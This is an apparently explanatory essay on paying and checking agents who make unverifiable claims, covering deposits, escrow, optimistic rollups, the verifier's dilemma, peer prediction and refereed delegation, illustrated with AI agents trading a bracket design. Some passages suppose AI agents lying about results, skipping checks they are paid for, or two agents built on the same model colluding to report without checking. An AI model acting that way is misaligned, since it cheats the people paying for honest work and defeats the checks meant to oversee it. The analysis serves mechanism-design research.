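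The default matters more when one side can prove its case cheaply. Suppose B has run the simulation on a secure processor and can supply a signed result for $1. If A gets a refund unless B supplies that result, B will spend the dollar when its claim is true and can't collect when it's false. Likewise, in the Facebook example, a claim that the group of 300 friends exists should be doubted if nobody produces the group. If the claim is that no such group exists, the agreement might instead pay the claimant unless somebody produces one. The lack of a counterexample would then be weak support for the claim, since people might not have searched very hard.

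Courts have default rules too. The person who sues usually has to prove the case, and Scott and Triantis point out that a deposit can decide who has to sue. A buyer who has paid a deposit must sue to get it back, but without a deposit the seller must sue for the price. Some contracts set the burden of proof directly. DAOU Systems, an American company, agreed to presume that its directors were entitled to have their legal costs covered unless someone proved otherwise by "clear and convincing evidence". Scott and Triantis argue that choosing such rules in advance can make disputes cheaper and vague terms more practical.

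### When both sides can buy proof

The burden of proof can fall on both sides. In *The Division of Surplus and the Burden of Proof* (Kattwinkel and Preusser, 2025), an investor and a firm divide a profit whose size only the firm knows. The firm can easily prove that it has money by handing it over, but it needs an auditor's report to prove that it has nothing more. The investor can also pay for an investigation, and evidence from either side is conclusive.

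The firm first hands over what it says is the whole profit. It can then try to obtain proof of the profit, and is more likely to succeed if it spends more. The investor investigates only if the firm shows no proof, and then with a probability that depends on the amount handed over. If hidden money turns up, the investor takes everything. Otherwise the firm gets a refund, which may depend on whether the firm, the investor or nobody supplied proof. A firm that hid money won't look for proof, since the proof would reveal what it hid.

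When a firm proves its own honesty, the extra refund that keeps total costs lowest equals the cost of the investigation that the proof makes unnecessary. Suppose the investigation would cost the investor $4 on average, and the firm must spend $20e² to obtain proof with probability e. If proof brings an extra refund of R, the firm chooses e = R/40. The two sides together spend an average of 20e² + 4(1 − e), which is smallest when e is 10 per cent and R is $4. But the investor pays the extra refund if the firm obtains proof and pays for the investigation if it doesn't. Its own average cost is 40e² + 4(1 − e), so it would rather offer $2 and get proof 5 per cent of the time.

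The reward has another use, because only an honest firm can collect it. A firm with more profit has more to gain by hiding some, so the investor may offer a larger reward to keep it honest. Kattwinkel and Preusser prove that these two purposes produce a surprisingly uneven pattern. As the amount handed over rises, the investor investigates less, but the firm's own effort to find proof goes down, up, down, up and down again:

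- For the lowest profits, firms have no temptation to lie. The reward only saves on investigations, and it shrinks as they become rarer.
- For somewhat higher profits, the investor raises the reward to encourage honesty.
- In the middle range, the reward is at the level that keeps total costs lowest. The investor also gives a refund when its own investigation clears the firm.
- For high profits, that refund has used up all the money the investor can offer, so it raises the reward for the firm's proof above the cost-saving level.
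- For the very highest profits, still larger rewards would cost too much, and the investor gives a refund even if nobody proves anything.

They also prove that the investor should never be certain to investigate. Townsend's loan, with its automatic audit in bankruptcy, is therefore never the best contract in their model. This result depends partly on their assumption that the first bit of effort costs almost nothing. The bracket simulation doesn't fit that assumption, because it produces no result until somebody has paid for the whole run.

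The cost-saving reward carries over more easily. If B can supply a proof and A can check it for a combined cost of less than $2.81, the cost of the best random audit, the two gain by skipping the audit. A $1 signed result would qualify, but a $50 cryptographic proof would be too expensive.

### Deposits that both sides can lose

In a *double-deposit escrow*, buyer and seller each put up money they could lose by cheating, much as allies have sometimes exchanged hostages so that each had something to lose by betraying the other. *Solving the Buyer and Seller's Dilemma* (Asgaonkar and Krishnamachari, 2018) mentions a hostage exchange from Julius Caesar's account of his wars in Gaul. In BitHalo, an escrow system David Zimbeck described in 2014, both parties place deposits and then exchange the goods and the payment. No judge is involved, and they get their deposits back only if both confirm that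 the trade went well.

Suppose A and B each deposit $30 in escrow, and A also deposits the $20 price. If both confirm the trade after B delivers the design, B receives $50 and A gets its $30 back. If either refuses to confirm, the program destroys all $80. Honest trade is an equilibrium as long as B expects A to refuse to confirm if the bracket is cracked, because B would then lose its deposit by cheating.

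But A has no reason to carry out that threat. A gets $30 back if it confirms, whether the bracket is sound or cracked, and nothing if it refuses. Game theorists therefore ask for a *subgame perfect equilibrium*, in which every party would still want to follow its plan when the time comes. Here a self-interested A confirms whatever it receives, so B can deliver anything. The arrangement works only if B believes that A would give up $30 out of spite or to protect its reputation.

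The deposits also invite extortion. After delivering a good design, B has $50 at stake, and A can refuse to confirm unless B sends it $45. This threat is as empty as the other one unless A can bind itself to carry it out, which a blockchain makes possible. *Game theory on the blockchain* (Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach, 2021) shows how a player can make an otherwise empty threat believable by deploying a program that commits it to act against its own interest later. A could lock $100 in a separate program that destroys the money if A confirms without having received the $45. A would then rather lose its $30 deposit than confirm, and B does better by paying. B could do the same to A, so whoever commits first has the advantage. Larger deposits let an extortionist demand more.

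Such a program could also make A's honest threat believable by binding A to refuse cracked brackets. But the program would need information about which brackets were cracked, and getting that information costs $100.

In *Side Contract Commitment Attacks on Blockchains*, Landis and Schwartzbach (2023) examined two published escrow designs for online sales. One still works when the parties can deploy programs that commit them to a strategy in advance. In the other, a seller can use such a program to force a buyer to reject goods that have arrived, and the buyer loses its deposit. They also found that a computer can efficiently test any two-player agreement for this weakness if each player sees every move. Agents could therefore test simple escrow terms before signing, though the problem is much harder in general.

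### A complaint that a program can check

Asgaonkar and Krishnamachari try to avoid the deadlock by letting the escrow program judge complaints. Their method is for digital goods that the buyer can identify in advance by a *hash*, a short fingerprint computed from the file. With the same amounts as before, it works as follows:

1. B publishes the price, the file's hash and a number that identifies the sale, and deposits $30.
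2. A pays in the $20 price and a $30 deposit.
3. B signs the file together with the sale number, encrypts it and sends it to A.
4. A decrypts the file, computes its hash and either accepts or complains. To complain, it gives the program what B signed.
5. If A accepts, B gets the price and both get their deposits back. If A complains, the program computes the hash itself. If the file is wrong, A gets all its money back and B loses its deposit. If the file is right, B gets the price and A loses its deposit.

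If A submits something that doesn't decrypt, the program can't determine whether B sent it or A made it up, so it destroys both deposits and the price. If A doesn't respond, the money stays locked permanently.

Asgaonkar and Krishnamachari conclude that honest trade is the only subgame perfect equilibrium as long as both deposits are above zero. But their analysis leaves out the buyer's option to accept a bad delivery. Suppose B sends gibberish. If A complains, it loses the entire $50 it put in, whereas if it accepts, it gets its deposit back and loses only the $20 price. A therefore does better to accept, and B earns the full price without having designed anything. Larger deposits make this worse because A loses more by complaining.

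Even without this gap, the method would only prove that A received the right file, because a hash can't show whether the bracket in it is sound. Asgaonkar and Krishnamachari say that the problem becomes much harder, and perhaps impossible to solve without a trusted third party, if the buyer can't verify the goods. They also leave out people willing to lose money to hurt the other side.

### Betting on the arbiter

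An arbiter lets the parties trade things that a program can't inspect, such as a book or a roof repair. In *An Incentive-Compatible Smart Contract for Decentralized Commerce* (Schwartzbach, 2020), the buyer puts the price in escrow and the seller delivers. If the buyer stays silent, the delivery counts as accepted. A buyer who says that nothing arrived must place a wager, λ, on winning the dispute. The seller can then match the wager and go to the arbiter, or give up, which returns the price and the wager to the buyer. Ignoring the dispute counts as giving up. If the dispute goes to the arbiter, the winner receives the price and its own wager, and the loser's wager pays the arbiter.

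Suppose the arbiter is wrong with probability γ. An honest seller gains by fighting a dispute if S(1 − γ) is greater than λγ. A dishonest seller does better to give up if Sγ is less than λ(1 − γ). The wager must therefore satisfy

Sγ/(1 − γ) < λ < S(1 − γ)/γ.

For a $20 price and an arbiter that is wrong 10 per cent of the time, any wager between $2.22 and $180 works. With a $20 wager, fighting a dispute earns an honest seller $16 on average and costs a dishonest one $16. Schwartzbach proves that honest trade is then the only subgame perfect equilibrium, so disputes never reach the arbiter. No wager works if the arbiter is wrong half the time or more, and changing what winners and losers receive doesn't remove that limit. If the arbiter decides by coin toss and the wager is $20, honesty is still an equilibrium, but neither side would lose anything by cheating. Fees also matter, because an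 honest seller would give up if responding cost it $16 or more.

Schwartzbach also suggests discouraging delay by having each party post a further deposit that shrinks if the party answers late. For example, an agent might have one day to respond without penalty and then lose its deposit steadily over the next two days, so answering at the end of the second day would cost it half the deposit.

For the bracket, the arbiter would need to run the program, so the loser's wager should be at least $100. By the formula above, a $100 wager on a $20 payment works only if the arbiter is wrong less than one time in six. A careful full run should easily be that accurate. The harder problem, as in Mamageishvili and Schlegel's file sale, is that the buyer has to know the truth already, and A doesn't.

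A could dispute the claim anyway, hoping that a dishonest B would give up. If the run is always accurate, A gains $20 when the bracket is cracked and loses $100 when it is sound, so a dispute is worthwhile only if A thinks the claim has more than a five-in-six chance of being false. Only half of B's designs are cracked, so A still wouldn't dispute. This is nevertheless an improvement on the plain threat to check, which was never worth carrying out. A smaller wager would make disputes more attractive but wouldn't cover the cost of the run. B also loses nothing by making a false claim and giving up when challenged. If B had to post a deposit before making its claim, it could lose money by doing this.

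### Terms in two proposals for AI agents

*PACT* (Sharma, 2026) proposes a standard contract for paid work between agents, in which the seller posts such a deposit. The paper is a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. Both agents sign the contract, which states the task, deadline, price, method of checking, seller's deposit and time allowed for challenges. A service called a facilitator holds the money but does not decide the outcome. It would normally pay the seller on delivery, so the seller keeps the payment if no one challenges the work.

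Anyone who challenges the work must put up a stake and loses it if the challenge fails. If the challenge succeeds, the seller loses its deposit, and the facilitator takes back whatever part of the payment the seller hasn't spent. The deposit pays the challenger's documented costs and a small bounty, and neither side gets the rest. For work that a computer can repeat exactly, the evidence is the record of a second run that failed.

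These terms help A because B's deposit would cover the $100 run if the run exposed a false claim. But the deposit would have to be more than five times the $20 price, and the draft doesn't set an amount. Sellers state a deposit in their bids, and the buyer ranks bids by price alone unless it has announced another rule. A seller could therefore win the job with a low price and a $5 deposit, and nobody would then spend $100 to check its work. A buyer using these terms for expensive checks should set a minimum deposit.

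PACT also makes the proxy explicit. If the task description conflicts with the acceptance test, the test takes precedence. If a contract described a bracket that lasts ten years but used the coarse simulation as its test, B would be paid if its bracket passed the simulation. Sharma expects sellers to base their prices on the test, which is sensible but leaves the buyer with all the risk of a poor test.

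*Bonded Recourse for Smart-Contract Settlement of Compensable Agent Side Effects* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) covers damage an agent does while working, such as deleting too many rows from a customer's database. Before the agent acts, its operator posts a deposit and registers what the agent may touch, how to repair a mistake, how to calculate compensation and what evidence counts. After a failure, the agent's system tries to repair the damage, and the deposit pays for what remains. In the database example, compensation is capped at $1,000 and depends on the number of lost rows and the length of the outage. These two measures are proxies for the customer's real loss, which would be much harder to prove.

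The rules for missing evidence are more detailed than PACT's. If anyone can replay the action from public records, or the database provider has signed a record of it, the claim goes through automatically unless somebody challenges it. If only the operator's own software signed the record, the claim goes to an arbiter. If the claimant has only its own account, the contract's default applies. If the record of the repair doesn't arrive on time, the deposit stays frozen until the default or an arbiter settles the claim, so an operator can't free its deposit just by withholding evidence.

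Bindschaedler and colleagues set the deposit at ten times the maximum payout, or $10,000 for a $1,000 limit. They chose this multiple to cover several failures at once, not to deter lying. In their simulations, the deposit covered bursts of up to eight failures but was too small for sixteen. A deposit equal to the maximum payout was enough for single failures. Compared with repairs alone, the system cut uncompensated harm by about half. An ordinary escrow company using the same payout rule did exactly as well, so the blockchain's advantage is not having to trust that company.

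The simulated losses were about five times as high when claimants exaggerated and nobody challenged them. A challenger can expect to profit only if a claim is more likely false than true, when both parties stake the same amount and inspection is cheap. Bindschaedler and colleagues' design includes no payment for monitoring claims, and they acknowledge that small or unusual claims may go unexamined.

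The escrow itself can also be too expensive for small claims. Bindschaedler and colleagues estimate that settling one undisputed claim would cost less than a cent at the fees they measured on a test network, but $278 at the fees they assumed for a busier, live network. The higher figure is 28 per cent of a $1,000 payout and nearly fourteen times the cost of the bracket design.

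## Accepting a claim unless someone challenges it

Sharma's draft standard pays the seller on delivery unless somebody objects in time. Engineers call this approach *optimistic*, because the escrow program treats a claim as true until someone disputes it. For the bracket, it could work as follows:

1. B claims that the program outputs YES and places a $1,000 deposit in escrow next to A's $20.
2. A *challenge period* begins, say one day, during which anyone can run the program and compare the result.
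3. If nobody objects, the escrow program pays B the $20 and returns the deposit.
4. Anyone who thinks the claim is false can challenge it by placing a deposit too.
5. A referee decides the dispute, usually without repeating the whole run, and the loser's deposit goes to the winner.

When nobody objects, settling the claim costs only the wait, and tying up $1,000 for a day costs about 14 cents.

Tomašev and colleagues recommend this workflow for AI agents that delegate tasks. The agent doing the work places a stake in escrow before it starts. Its work counts as successful unless the delegating agent challenges it within the dispute period and posts a matching bond. If a program can't resolve the dispute, a panel of human experts or AI agents rules on it, and the escrow program then releases the stake or takes it. An error discovered after the deadline costs the worker no money but lowers its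 reputation score. The lower score could matter if a bracket cracks in its sixth year and B still trades under the same name.

The matching bond discourages agents from challenging claims they haven't checked. If one claim in ten were false, a challenger that picked claims at random would lose, on average, $900 for every $100 it won.

The largest optimistic systems are *rollups*, services that carry out transactions away from a main blockchain, then post to it the transaction data and claims about the results. The three leading rollups on the Ethereum blockchain held over $30 billion in February 2025, according to *Economic Censorship Games in Fraud Proofs* (Berger, Felten and colleagues, 2025). These rollups allow about a week for challenges.

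### The verifier's dilemma

An outside checker faces the same problem A faced when A chose which claims to check. Suppose the checker can run the bracket program for $100 and wins B's $1,000 deposit if the claim is false. The checker and B again settle into a pattern where 10 per cent of claims are false and the checker runs the program for about 2 per cent of all claims.

Let q be the share of claims that are false and α the chance that the checker runs the program. The checker is indifferent between checking and not checking when q × $1,000 = $100. With a bracket it knows to be cracked, B is indifferent between lying and staying silent when α × $1,000 = (1 − α) × $20. In general,

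q = C/D and α = S/(S + D).

The cheating rate equals the cost of a check divided by the reward for catching a false claim. It doesn't depend on how much B gains by lying, and no finite reward brings it to zero. The checker also checks less often when the deposit is larger. With a $10,000 deposit, it would check only one claim in 500.

A pays for all this, losing an average of $1.96 a claim to lies that nobody catches. B loses the same amount in forfeited deposits, which the checker spends on runs. If the escrow program were bound to audit 2 per cent of claims, A would pay about as much, but B would have no reason to lie. Letting a volunteer decide whether to check therefore saves A no money, and A still receives cracked brackets.

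Luu, Teutsch and colleagues (2015) named this problem the *verifier's dilemma* in *Demystifying Incentives in the Consensus Computer*. They described it among blockchain miners, who compete to add blocks of transactions and are supposed to check each other's blocks. Checking takes effort that a miner could put into its own next block, so a self-interested miner may accept blocks unchecked. In July 2015 some Bitcoin miners built on an invalid block without checking it, and the network briefly split.

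The same equilibrium appears in designs for AI. *opML* (Conway, So and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that runs AI models outside a blockchain and posts their answers, which are accepted unless someone challenges them. The submitter cheats with probability C/(R + L), where R is the checker's reward and L is what the checker loses if a false answer gets through. Cheating also saves the submitter the cost of running the model, so the checker has to check more often, with probability (S + C)/(S + D) in the notation used here. With the bracket's figures, this probability would be 12 per cent instead of 2.

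The dilemma is tolerable for rollups because a check costs far less than the deposits. Mamageishvili and Felten (2023), in *Incentive Schemes for Rollup Validators*, consider a rollup that holds $1 billion. The claimant deposits $1 million, each checker deposits $100,000, and a check costs $1. With one checker, fewer than one claim in a million is false. To get the same rate of false claims for the bracket, B would have to deposit more than $100 million.

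Mamageishvili and Felten recommend using as few checkers as possible, with spares only in case some go offline, because adding checkers makes cheating more common in their model. A single checker checks 99.9 per cent of claims, but with twelve checkers, each checks only 44 per cent. The chance that nobody checks a claim stays at one in a thousand, but false claims become nearly six times as frequent because the checkers have to share the reward.

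Conway and colleagues are more hopeful that adding checkers helps, since a single honest checker is enough to expose a false answer. They calculate that ten checkers protect the system 99.9 per cent of the time even if each has an even chance of being malicious. This calculation assumes that the checkers fail independently, but when cheating is rare, all ten have the same reason not to check.

Landis (2023), in *Incentive Non-Compatibility of Optimistic Rollups*, also allows checkers to challenge blindly. In the worked example, both sides deposit the same sum, a search costs one twenty-fourth of it, and a successful challenger wins half of the claimant's deposit. Landis reports an equilibrium in which 30 per cent of claims are false, but that can't be right, because the checker would then do better by searching every time. With these figures, the equilibrium rate of false claims is one in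 twelve, which is again the cost of a search divided by the reward. Landis's broader conclusion, that full honesty isn't an equilibrium, still holds.

*Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proves that if checkers report only "success" or "fail", no set of payments produces an equilibrium in which the claimant is always honest and the checkers always check. If the claimant is always honest, every check ends in "success", so a checker that reports "success" without checking receives the same payment and saves the cost. The proof assumes that checking costs something and that true claims always pass. Any fix therefore has to introduce some false claims or have checkers report more than "success" or "fail".

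### Planting errors for checkers to find

Jason Teutsch, one of Luu's co-authors, later founded Truebit, a system that does calculations for blockchain programs. *A scalable verification solution for blockchains* (2019) explains how Truebit deals with the dilemma. About once in a thousand tasks, the system forces the agent doing the calculation to submit a wrong answer, and a checker that reports it wins a jackpot. Checkers can't predict which tasks will have these errors, so they have a reason to check every task even if nobody ever cheats.

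The jackpot for finding a planted error has to cover all the checks that find nothing. If a run costs $100 and one claim in a thousand contains a planted error, the jackpot must be at least $100,000, so any cap on jackpots also limits the size of the tasks. Planting errors in one claim in ten would lower the minimum to $1,000, because the checker would count on finding planted errors, instead of B's lies, to make checking worthwhile. Either way, the jackpots cost at least $100 a claim on average, and A gains only $10 from a sound bracket.

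Planted errors give a checker a reason to do the run, but they are affordable for the bracket only if the escrow program first picks one claim in fifty at random and sends only those for checking. This lowers the average cost to $2 a claim.

Somebody has to know where the deliberate errors are, and that person could tip off a friend or collect the jackpot through a second account. Landis adds that if only the organisation behind a rollup makes deliberate errors, checkers may look only at that organisation's claims. Landis also suggests hiding rewards in the calculation itself, where a checker could find them by doing the work but not by challenging at random. Nobody would then have to make a false claim, though the rewards would still have to cover the cost of finding them.

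*A Predictable Incentive Mechanism for TrueBit* (2018) removes jackpots. Several chosen agents each submit an answer, and a dispute follows if the answers differ. Each agent must submit an answer, whereas a lazy checker in the original design can stay silent. Using several agents at least doubles the cost, to $200 or more for the bracket, and the mechanism works only if the agents can't copy from each other.

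### Making checkers show that they checked

Conway and colleagues use an *attention challenge*, which works like a teacher calling on pupils at random. The submitter first posts a fingerprint that commits it to a result without revealing it. Each checker then computes a fingerprint of the result combined with its own address, and must respond if that fingerprint falls below a set threshold. Only a checker that knows the result can tell whether it must respond, and a checker that gets this wrong pays a penalty. If the penalty times the chance of having to respond is greater than the cost of a check, a checker always does better by checking, and cheating is no longer profitable.

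Conway and colleagues estimate that the attention challenge adds $0.002 to the cost of each request for an AI answer that costs $0.001 to compute. Each checker deposits $1 and has to respond to one request in a thousand.

The bracket agreement would need two changes. A lazy checker could compute the fingerprint for YES without running anything, because there are only two possible answers. The agreement should therefore ask for the final state of the simulation, which nobody can guess. The checker would also have to do a $100 run for every claim to learn whether it must respond. Mamageishvili and Felten find that payments to checkers for these responses must average at least the full cost of checking.

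When a claim is drawn at random for checking, however, the idea fills a gap in the audits described earlier, where the person hired for the $100 run could keep the fee and report YES without doing the run. B would seal the final state when it makes its claim. A randomly chosen checker would do the run and submit the final state it found, and the escrow program would pay the checker $110 if the two states matched. Checking one claim in fifty would cost an average of $2.20 per claim.

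This catches lazy checkers but not bribed ones. A lying B could give the checker the false final state to copy. If the checker would win $1,000 by exposing B, and B would keep $1,020 if the checker stayed quiet, a bribe of $1,010 leaves both better off. To prevent this, the checker should have to put down its own deposit and face some risk of a second check.

Zhao and colleagues ask for richer evidence in a system for training AI models. Training has many stages, each with some random choices that anyone can reproduce from a published number. In some stages, chosen secretly, the trainer instead uses one of two alternative numbers, which do the model no harm. A checker repeats a few stages and earns a reward for each alternative it identifies. If it finds a mismatch, it has to repeat the stage again to learn which of the two alternatives the trainer used. If a fifth of the stages contain alternatives,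 the reward for identifying one must be more than eleven times the cost of repeating a stage.

This system takes far less computing than repeating the whole training, but it suits training better than it suits brackets. A trainer who cheats to save computing must skip many stages to save much, so a few random checks will probably find one. B cheats to change the answer and may need to falsify only one stretch in a hundred, which a few random checks could easily miss.

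### Comparing checkers' reports

Sometimes no trusted party knows the answer a checker should have found. *It Takes Two* (Zhao, Chen and Zhou, 2024) sets checkers' pay by comparing their reports with each other, a method called *peer prediction*. It combines this method with planted marks, so that honest reports vary even if nobody cheats.

Suppose one run in five contains a harmless mark that a checker can find only by doing the $100 run. Two checkers report separately whether they found one. The payments below are one set that works:

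| Checker's report | Other checker reports a mark | Other checker reports no mark |
|---|---|---|
| Mark | +$110 | −$50 |
| No mark | −$500 | +$110 |

If the other checker is honest, a checker that does the run and reports truthfully earns $10 after costs. One that always reports "no mark" without looking loses $12 on average, and one that always reports a mark loses $18. Zhao and colleagues prove that such payments exist under fairly mild conditions, and that they still work if a small share of claims are false or a few checkers are malicious.

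The guarantee depends on the other checkers being honest. If both checkers here always report "no mark" without running anything, each earns $110, compared with $10 for checking honestly. Two AI agents built on the same model might both adopt this strategy without communicating. An escrow program that has a record of where the marks are should therefore pay according to the marks rather than by comparing reports. Comparing reports also takes two runs, which would cost $4.40 a claim at a 2 per cent audit rate.

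### Watchers

Letting anyone watch for false claims without first posting a deposit is another way to seek more checking, but Mamageishvili and Felten find that such a watcher never checks when there is also one regular checker. The watcher wins only when the regular checker has missed a lie. Using the bracket's figures, if 10 per cent of claims are false and the regular checker catches 2 per cent of those, the watcher expects to win $98 from a run that costs $100. A fixed salary for watching wouldn't help, because the watcher would receive it whether or not it checked.

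Watchers are more useful if they have their own reasons to check claims. Landis notes that frequent users of a rollup may run its software anyway, to protect their own transactions or because they need the data. One of B's thirty buyers might likewise run the bracket program before putting the part in an aircraft. If reporting the result then costs only $1, that buyer will challenge whenever it finds a false claim. B will be deterred only if it thinks there is at least a 2 per cent chance that such a buyer exists.

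### Cheaters who challenge themselves

A cheater may be able to win back its own deposit. *Hollow Victory* (Lee, 2025) describes a claimant that also controls a challenger account. When an honest checker challenges the false claim, the claimant uses this second account to challenge it too, and arranges to lose to that account first. If the winner receives the whole deposit, the claimant loses nothing and the honest checker gets no reward for its work.

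Even without a second account, a cheating claimant can auction off the right to be the first challenger to win the dispute. Challengers have already paid for their checks and get nothing if they come second, so they may bid almost the whole reward, which would return most of the deposit to the claimant. Lee proposes holding rewards in escrow for a time and having challengers submit sealed challenges that they reveal later.

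Destroying part of a forfeited deposit also helps deter B from challenging itself, but it makes the dilemma worse. If the escrow program destroys half of B's $1,000 deposit, B loses at least $500 by challenging itself. An honest checker's reward also falls to $500, so the share of claims that must be false to make checking worthwhile rises to 20 per cent.

Lee, Nguyen and Lee (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Incentive Design for Challenge-based Blockchain Protocols*, examine whether one set of rules can protect honest challengers from losses and still punish the cheater. No rules can do both if only one challenger wins the reward and challengers can pay for an earlier place in the order. Honest challengers then either lose the reward to an account the cheater controls or spend their profit on bids. If the order is random, the reward must grow with the number of challengers. For example, if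 five challengers each spend $100 to find an error, the reward must be at least $500 for them to break even on average.

They find that both goals are possible if all valid challengers share the reward. Suppose five challengers split half of B's $1,000 deposit, and two of them belong to B. Each receives $100, so the three honest challengers recover what they spent on checking, while B gets back $200 and loses $800. But the proof applies only if the cheater controls fewer than half of the challengers. If B used eight accounts against the same three honest challengers, each share would fall to about $45. Honest challengers are also paid only when the claim is false, so each still loses $100 when checking a true one.

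### Blocking and delaying a challenge

A challenge is useless if it doesn't reach the ledger before the deadline. Ethereum adds a block of transactions every twelve seconds, and whoever assembles a block decides what goes into it. A cheater can therefore bribe the assemblers to leave a challenge out.

Berger and colleagues model this as a bidding contest. The defender must get N messages into a period of T blocks and offers a fee for each. The attacker sees each offer and can outbid it. They prove that the attacker can always win if its budget is at least (T − N + 1)/N times the defender's, and that otherwise the defender can. The defender does best by dividing its budget equally among its N messages. The attacker can let N − 1 of them through and still win, but it has to outbid the defender in the remaining T − N + 1 blocks.

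One estimate for the rollup Arbitrum assumes a week of about 50,000 blocks, a dispute of up to 60 messages and an attacker who could steal $10 billion. The defender would then need $12 million to get its messages into blocks. However, about 2 per cent of block assemblers use standard software that takes the best-paying transactions, and an attacker would have to fill those assemblers' entire blocks to keep a message out. This reduces the amount the defender needs to $5.6 million. If each member of a committee of about twenty could add a message to a block, the defender would need less than $1 million.

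B would pay up to $1,020 to block a challenge to a false claim. If the dispute takes ten messages, the formula gives these budgets for the checker:

| Challenge period | Blocks | Budget needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 50 | $249 |
| 1 hour | 300 | $35 |
| 1 day | 7,200 | $1.42 |
| 1 week | 50,400 | $0.20 |

A day is therefore long enough to make bribery a poor strategy for B, if the checker can also finish its run in that time. Rollups still wait a week because an attacker who controlled enough of Ethereum could block every challenge at once, and the Ethereum community expects to need up to seven days to organise a response. Small agreements with a one-day period would remain exposed to this attack. Berger and colleagues also leave out attackers who open several disputes at once, which could force the defender to send more messages.

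Delay can also hurt an honest claimant. In Conway and colleagues' system, dishonest challengers can dispute a true answer one after another, and each dispute postpones the payment. If every challenger had to match B's $1,000 deposit, it would cost $10,000 to delay a $20 payment with ten false challenges. If each challenger had to deposit only $5, a competitor could freeze B's deposit through ten disputes for $50.

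## Settling a dispute by checking a single step

If a checker disputes B's claim about the bracket, a referee has to decide between them. A referee with $100 to spend could run the program, but a smart contract on a blockchain can't. Cryptographers have found a way for the referee to decide by running only one step, as long as one side ran the whole program honestly.

If two records of a calculation start from the same point and end differently, they must diverge at some step. For example, suppose each step of a procedure squares a number, adds 1 and keeps only the last two digits. The procedure starts at 7 and runs for eight steps. A says the result is 01 and B says it is 30.

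| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's record | 50 | 01 | 02 | 05 | 26 | 77 | 30 | 01 |
| B's record | 50 | 01 | 02 | 05 | 26 | 76 | 77 | 30 |

The referee first asks for the number after step 4. Both have 05, so their numbers must first differ in the second half. They have different numbers after step 6 but both have 26 after step 5, so they disagree about the result of step 6. The referee squares 26, adds 1 and gets 677, so A's 77 is right. B forgot to add the 1. B then did steps 7 and 8 correctly from the wrong number, so checking only the last step would not have exposed the mistake.

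Three questions were enough for eight steps, and each doubling of the length adds one more. A run of 2^40 steps, or about 1.1 trillion, takes 40 questions.

*Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers* (Canetti, Riva and Rothblum, 2011) turned this idea into a method for a client with little computing power. The client gives the same task to several servers and gets the right answer if at least one of them is honest. The prototype, Quin, handled ordinary Windows programs on commercial cloud servers. The method is called refereed delegation, after the journal version, *Refereed delegation of computation* (2013). According to *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026), rollups such as Arbitrum and Optimism now settle disputes this way.

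### Committing to a trillion steps

In a real program, the state after each step is everything in the computer's memory, which may fill gigabytes. The parties can't send a trillion of these states to a referee, so they send hashes instead. A *hash tree* also lets each party commit to its whole record before it sees the other's answers.

To build a Merkle tree for the eight-step example, a party hashes each of the eight states. It then joins neighbouring hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, repeating this to get four hashes, then two, then one, called the root. Changing one digit in any state changes every hash above it, including the root. Nobody knows a practical way to find two different inputs with the same hash, so publishing the root commits the party to the entire record without revealing it.

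The party can later prove that a particular state belongs to the record by revealing the state and the neighbouring hash at each level. The referee then recomputes the path up to the root. With 2^40 states, this takes 40 hashes, or 1,280 bytes at the usual 32 bytes each.

The tree also guides the search:

1. Each party publishes its root, and the two roots differ.
2. Each party reveals the two hashes directly below its root. The referee checks that they produce the root.
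3. If the left-hand hashes differ, the search moves left. If they match, so does everything below them, and the search moves right.
4. After 40 rounds, the referee reaches the first state on which the parties disagree.
5. The parties reveal what the referee needs from the state just before it, on which they agree, and the referee runs one step.

A party that reveals inconsistent hashes or misses a deadline loses. The referee receives only about five kilobytes of hashes during the search, so the delay can matter more than the amount of data. If the parties have an hour for each answer, forty rounds could take forty hours. Splitting the record into sixteen parts each round, instead of two, cuts the search to ten rounds.

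One step usually changes only a small part of the memory, so each state can have its own hash tree, and the parties need to reveal only the relevant part. Kong, Peikert and colleagues (2019) calculate in *Outsourcing Computation* that the extra work of keeping the tree up to date grows with the logarithm of the memory size. For a memory of a billion blocks, the tree has thirty levels, so each step requires about thirty hashes, which could easily take more computation than the step itself.

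*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) avoids most of this work by hashing only occasional checkpoints. With a hundred checkpoints, the parties first narrow a dispute to a hundredth of the run. They then repeat that stretch with a hundred finer checkpoints, and so on. Altogether they repeat just over 1 per cent of the run, which would cost each party about $1 for the bracket.

### Paying two agents who might collude

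Canetti, Riva and Rothblum assume that at least one server is honest. Kong and colleagues replace this assumption with payments. Their *Minimal Refereed Mechanism* has a client and two agents, Alice and Bob, and works as follows:

1. The client picks a fresh key that changes how the hashes come out, and gives the key and the program to both agents.
2. Each agent runs the program and privately submits the answer, the number of steps t, and the root of its hash tree.
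3. If the two reports match, the client pays each agent M(t) + b. M(t) is the cost of running t steps and building the tree, and b is a small profit.
4. If the reports differ, the client looks for the first disagreement and checks it. An agent that passes the checks receives 2(Mc + Map) + 2b, and an agent that fails receives nothing. Mc is the most an honest run can cost, and Map is the most an honest agent can spend on answering the client's questions.

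The root shows that an agent did the work, because nobody can work out the root without computing the whole record. The fresh key prevents an agent from reusing an old root. If the agents report different numbers of steps, the client checks whether the program had already stopped at the smaller number, so an agent can't earn more by inventing extra steps.

Suppose a run costs $100 including the hashes, a dispute costs $1 and b is $5. Matching reports earn $105 each, and winning a dispute earns $212. After costs, Alice's profit is:

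| Alice's choice | Bob submits a made-up report | Bob does the run |
|---|---|---|
| Submit the same made-up report | $105 | $0 |
| Do the run | $111 | $5 |

Alice and Bob would like to skip the run, submit the same made-up report and collect $105 each. But if Alice expects Bob to do this, she can earn $6 more by secretly doing the run and exposing him. This gain is always b + Map, however much the run costs. Bob can reason in the same way, so the plan fails. If either of them is honest, the other earns $5 by being honest and nothing by lying. The game is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which defecting means reporting honestly.

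An agent could also do only part of the run. If Alice knows that Bob will stop after a thousand steps and report that state as the result, she can win by running a thousand and one steps instead of the full run. An honest run is therefore not the best reply to every strategy, but Kong and colleagues prove that both agents do the run honestly in every equilibrium.

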